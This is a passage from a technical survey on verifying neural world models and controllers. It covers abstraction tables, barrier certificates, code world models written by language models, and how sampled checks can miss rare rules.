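| Query learning (Weiss and colleagues) | string classifier | up to 500 units | mostly 10–11 | up to 30 seconds | agreement on test strings |
| Fixed points (Sussillo and Barak) | memory network | 1,000 units | 8 stable points | — | linear approximation |
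| Program search (Michaud and colleagues) | binary adder | — | 4 clusters | — | proof for the program, tests for the network |
| Quantised bottleneck (Koul and colleagues) | game policy | code of 64 or 128 units | up to 2,621 | — | game scores |
| Finite-state controller (Hudák and colleagues) | policy | POMDP with 520,000 states | 3–6 memory states | — | exact value on a known model |
| Finite latent MDP (Delgrange and colleagues) | world model | 8 variables | 16,384 | — | average error, from samples |
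| Interval MDP (Adams and colleagues) | world model | 5 variables | 15,000 | 2 hours | proof for every state |
| Certified surrogate (Mathiesen and colleagues) | world model | 3 variables | 3.5 million boxes | 89 hours | proof of a maximum error |
| Factored abstraction (Nazeri and colleagues) | none (simulated robot) | 4 variables | 810,000 | — | 95 per cent confidence |
| Compressed abstraction (Majumdar and colleagues) | none (simulated car) | 5 variables | 30.7 million cell–input pairs | 56 hours | proof relative to a sampled table |
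| Cells in a latent space (Reed and colleagues) | neural controller | 26 numbers, reduced to 2 | — | 1.7 hours | 99.99 per cent confidence, for 48 per cent of the latent space |
| Adaptive splitting (*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*) | controller and image generator | 4 variables | — | fixed budget | proof for generated images, 92 per cent of starting states settled |
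| Combined analyses (*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*) | controller and image generator | 2 variables and the sun's height | 10,000 | 550 GPU-hours | proof for generated images, 82 per cent of cells settled |

The 26-dimensional system, an apparent exception, has only about two independent dimensions. Two of its 26 numbers are a robot's position, and the other 24 are distance readings from the robot's sensors. The obstacles don't move, so the position determines the readings. A grid over all 26 dimensions, with 20 intervals in each, would have about 7 × 10^33 cells, but a two-dimensional latent space can hold nearly everything that matters. Reed and colleagues have shown how to exploit such redundancy safely. Moving obstacles, such as forklifts, would each add at least two independent dimensions.

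The networks in the last two rows generate images, but only of states that known equations have already computed. No row covers a world model that predicts future camera images from past ones, as the Dreamer agents and large video models do. Nobody appears to have extracted a finite model with a useful guarantee from such a network. The colour image generator in the last row has 29,000 parameters. An earlier generator for the same task has 3.9 million, and its verification problem did not fit in the memory of an H100 GPU. Large video models have billions of parameters.

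### What limits each method

The number of dimensions matters much less for query learning than for methods based on cells, because a learner never has to divide the whole hidden space. The number of queries it needs depends on how many histories the network treats differently. For example, if a warehouse model tracks which of 20 shelves are full, every combination can lead to different predictions later. An exact automaton then needs 2^20 states, about a million, even if the network stores the same facts in 20 numbers. With five actions, L# would need on the order of 5.5 trillion queries, which would take about two months at a million queries per second.

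Unrolling a transformer, as Spieker and colleagues do, has a similar limit. Their 0.5 per cent cut-off allows at most 200 continuations at each step. Even three continuations per step would give about 59,000 paths after ten steps and 3.5 billion after twenty.

The builder of a finite latent model chooses the number of states in advance, so the model can always be kept to a manageable size. But the measured error, as with Lunar Lander, is far too large to bound a collision probability.

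### Smaller tables

Refinement can put the available cells where they are most useful. The method in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* chooses each cut according to why a cell is undecided. If the cell contains both safe and unsafe starting states, no bound can prove the whole cell safe or unsafe, so the method estimates the boundary between them from simulations that take little compute and cuts there. If all the states are safe but the bounds are too wide, it cuts along the variable that most changes the controller's actions. The choice of variable matters for camera-based systems because a wide cell produces a wide range of images, and some variables affect the image much more than others. On a cart that balances a pole using images, the method left 8 per cent of the starting states undecided, whereas cutting every dimension in half left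 22 per cent in the same time.

Two other methods shrink the table itself. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) describes building a small interval MDP for each time step by merging states with similar chances of success. This works only for properties with a time limit. *NNSynth* (2021) uses a neural network to choose a candidate action for each cell and computes transitions only for actions close to that candidate, which removes most of the actions but none of the cells.

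Compositional methods analyse the parts of a system separately and treat the influence of the other parts as a disturbance. Suppose 16 copies of the one-neuron memory are connected so that the other 15 together add at most 0.1 to each neuron's input. Cutting every neuron's range at −0.5 and 0.5 gives 3^16 joint cells, about 43 million. A compositional proof avoids these joint cells by applying the three-cell proof for a single neuron to each neuron in turn. That proof holds for every input up to 0.45. A hold input of at most 0.3 plus 0.1 from the others is within this limit, so each neuron keeps its memory whatever states the others are in. This argument fails if the others can add more than 0.15.

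The factored abstraction in the table and Delgrange and colleagues' division of a building into rooms rely on the same kind of separation. It suits several robots that rarely meet, but in a trained recurrent network most units influence most others, and treating all that influence as a disturbance would usually be too pessimistic.

Majumdar and colleagues compress the table instead. They keep it on disk and train two small networks on all of it, one to predict where each cell and input lead and one to predict backwards. A program then checks every entry, finds the largest errors, and enlarges every predicted box by those amounts. The enlarged boxes contain every original transition, so the compressed version is still sound.

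For the five-variable car, the two networks take 488 kB instead of 364 GB. Computing them took 50 hours, and finding a controller took another five. The larger boxes also add many transitions that were not in the table. A second version, which treats the corners of each box as classes to be predicted, takes 33 MB and reproduces the car's table almost exactly. Both versions save only working memory, because a program still has to compute the full table once and store it. For eight dimensions, even the smaller estimate above was 2,700 TB.

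GPUs compute each bound faster, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension. If a method's running time is proportional to the number of cells, a 1,000-fold speedup adds only about 2.3 dimensions at 20 intervals each, because 20^2.3 is about 1,000. The proofs for the braking car, which has two state variables, already ran on an H100.

### Proofs without a finite model

A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state. It proves safety if B is low at every starting state, high at every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. No run can then reach an unsafe state, and the proof doesn't require dividing the state space into cells.

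For the one-neuron memory, suppose that the neuron starts at −0.6 or below, receives only hold inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, and must never become positive. A suitable function is

B(h) = 10·relu(h + 0.6) − 10·relu(h + 0.5).

B is 0 for h up to −0.6, rises linearly to 1 at h = −0.5, and stays at 1 above that. Where B is already 1, it can't increase. Everywhere else, h is below −0.5, and a hold input takes h to at most tanh(−0.7) ≈ −0.604, where B is 0. So B never increases, and the neuron never turns positive.

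For random systems, the average of B over the possible next states must not exceed its current value. If B is never negative and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, its value at the start is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. In the warehouse MDP, let B be 1 at a collision, 0 at the dock and 0.002 in the corridor. If the robot always drives slowly, the average after one step from the corridor is 0.001 + 0.499 × 0.002 = 0.001998, which is below 0.002. The collision probability is therefore at most 0.2 per cent, consistent with the model checker's result.

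The function in the one-neuron example is a small network with two ReLUs. Abate describes how to find larger ones, called neural certificates, with the same loop of training and SMT solving used to certify a surrogate network. Here the solver searches for a state that violates the conditions on B.

Finding the certificate is the hard part, and Samari and colleagues point out that failing to find one does not show whether the system is safe. Some versions make the search easier by allowing B to rise a little for a few steps, provided it has not risen over a longer stretch. Gracia and Lahijanian consider barrier methods more conservative than abstractions and often restricted to properties with a time limit.

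Certificates also avoid only part of the growth. They need no stored transition table, but a solver must check their conditions over the whole state space. For a neural world model, the solver must handle the model and the certificate together. Solvers slow down quickly on such problems, as they did on the seven-variable spacecraft model. Mathiesen and colleagues divided that model's state space into boxes, which is faster, but the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the dimension.

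### World models written as code

A language model can write the world model as a program, so there is no need to extract one from a neural network. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns a game's written rules and some sample games into Python functions. These functions compute the next state, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. A standard search algorithm then uses them to plan. They tested the system on ten games, four of which they invented so that the language model could not have seen them before.

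The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) covers generated world models ranging from finite-state machines to complete simulators. A small enough finite-state machine can go straight into a model checker, but a simulator may have too many states even if its code is short and readable. For example, a stock-keeping program that tracks 0 to 99 units of each of ten products has 10^20 states. Proving a property of such a program usually takes induction, as in Michaud and colleagues' proof about binary addition.

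A correct program does not accumulate errors. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, tested this in three small simulated worlds with known rules. Programs written by a language model matched the true world throughout all 24 runs of 20 steps each. When a language model predicted each next state directly, it made at least one mistake in every run.

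Their programs are "verified" only in the weak sense that they run, keep to declared invariants (such as stock never being negative) and, optionally, pass a review by a second language model. When a weak model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, the check accepted all of them, although none was correct in every branch. The approach also needs a state made of named quantities, so it does not apply directly to camera images.

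### Rules that sampling misses

Developers often accept a generated program because it reproduces recorded transitions. The system in *Mind-Studio* (2026), for example, picks the candidate program that best predicts held-out recordings of a game. In August 2026, Aguilar Martín, in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, worked out what such checks can miss. The reasoning is the same as for Angluin's random tests. If a rule comes into play in a fraction r of random runs, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is

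(1 − r)^N.

In one experiment, a cart can earn a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. Random driving seldom reaches the wall, so a model that omits the wall often passes the check. In every episode, the planner that used such a model drove the cart into the wall, where it stayed.

When the samples did include the hidden rule, whether models recovered it depended on its shape. For the wall and a similar one-dimensional stop, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. For a region in the plane that freezes anything entering it, such as a disc, language models recovered the rule in none of 156 attempts. Better models may improve on this, but no model can learn a rule from samples that don't contain it, though it may still produce the rule from other information or by guessing.

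An error in code can also occupy a smaller region than an error in a smooth network. Suppose two models stretch distances by at most a factor L and their predictions differ by η at some point. Aguilar Martín proves that they must then differ by more than ε everywhere within (η − ε)/(2L) of that point. With L = 2, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that distance is 0.1, which gives random tests a reasonable chance of finding the error. The region has no such minimum size if a program has a wrong "if" statement, or if the real dynamics change abruptly, as they do at a wall.

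The companion paper, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), measures how much omitting a rule lowers a planner's win rate in a small board game. The rule, a tie-break, decides only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of those between competent players. A program without it matched every sampled transition and was right about at least 98 per cent of the states its planner visited. The planner won only 40.4 per cent of 4,800 games, compared with 49.5 per cent when both sides used the true rules. A check of 20 random games would miss the rule about 60 per cent of the time, so relying on that check lowers the expected win rate by 0.60 × 9.1, or about 5.5 percentage points.

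Giving the language models more examples of the rule in use did not make them write it, but they did encode rules stated in the instructions. Changing which games the check used also helped. Aguilar Martín built a game with hidden information and a faulty program for it. The program passed a check on 2,000 random games, then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 with a game played by a trusted planner exposed the fault. The equivalent in a warehouse would be to drive the planner's preferred routes under supervision before relying on its model of them.
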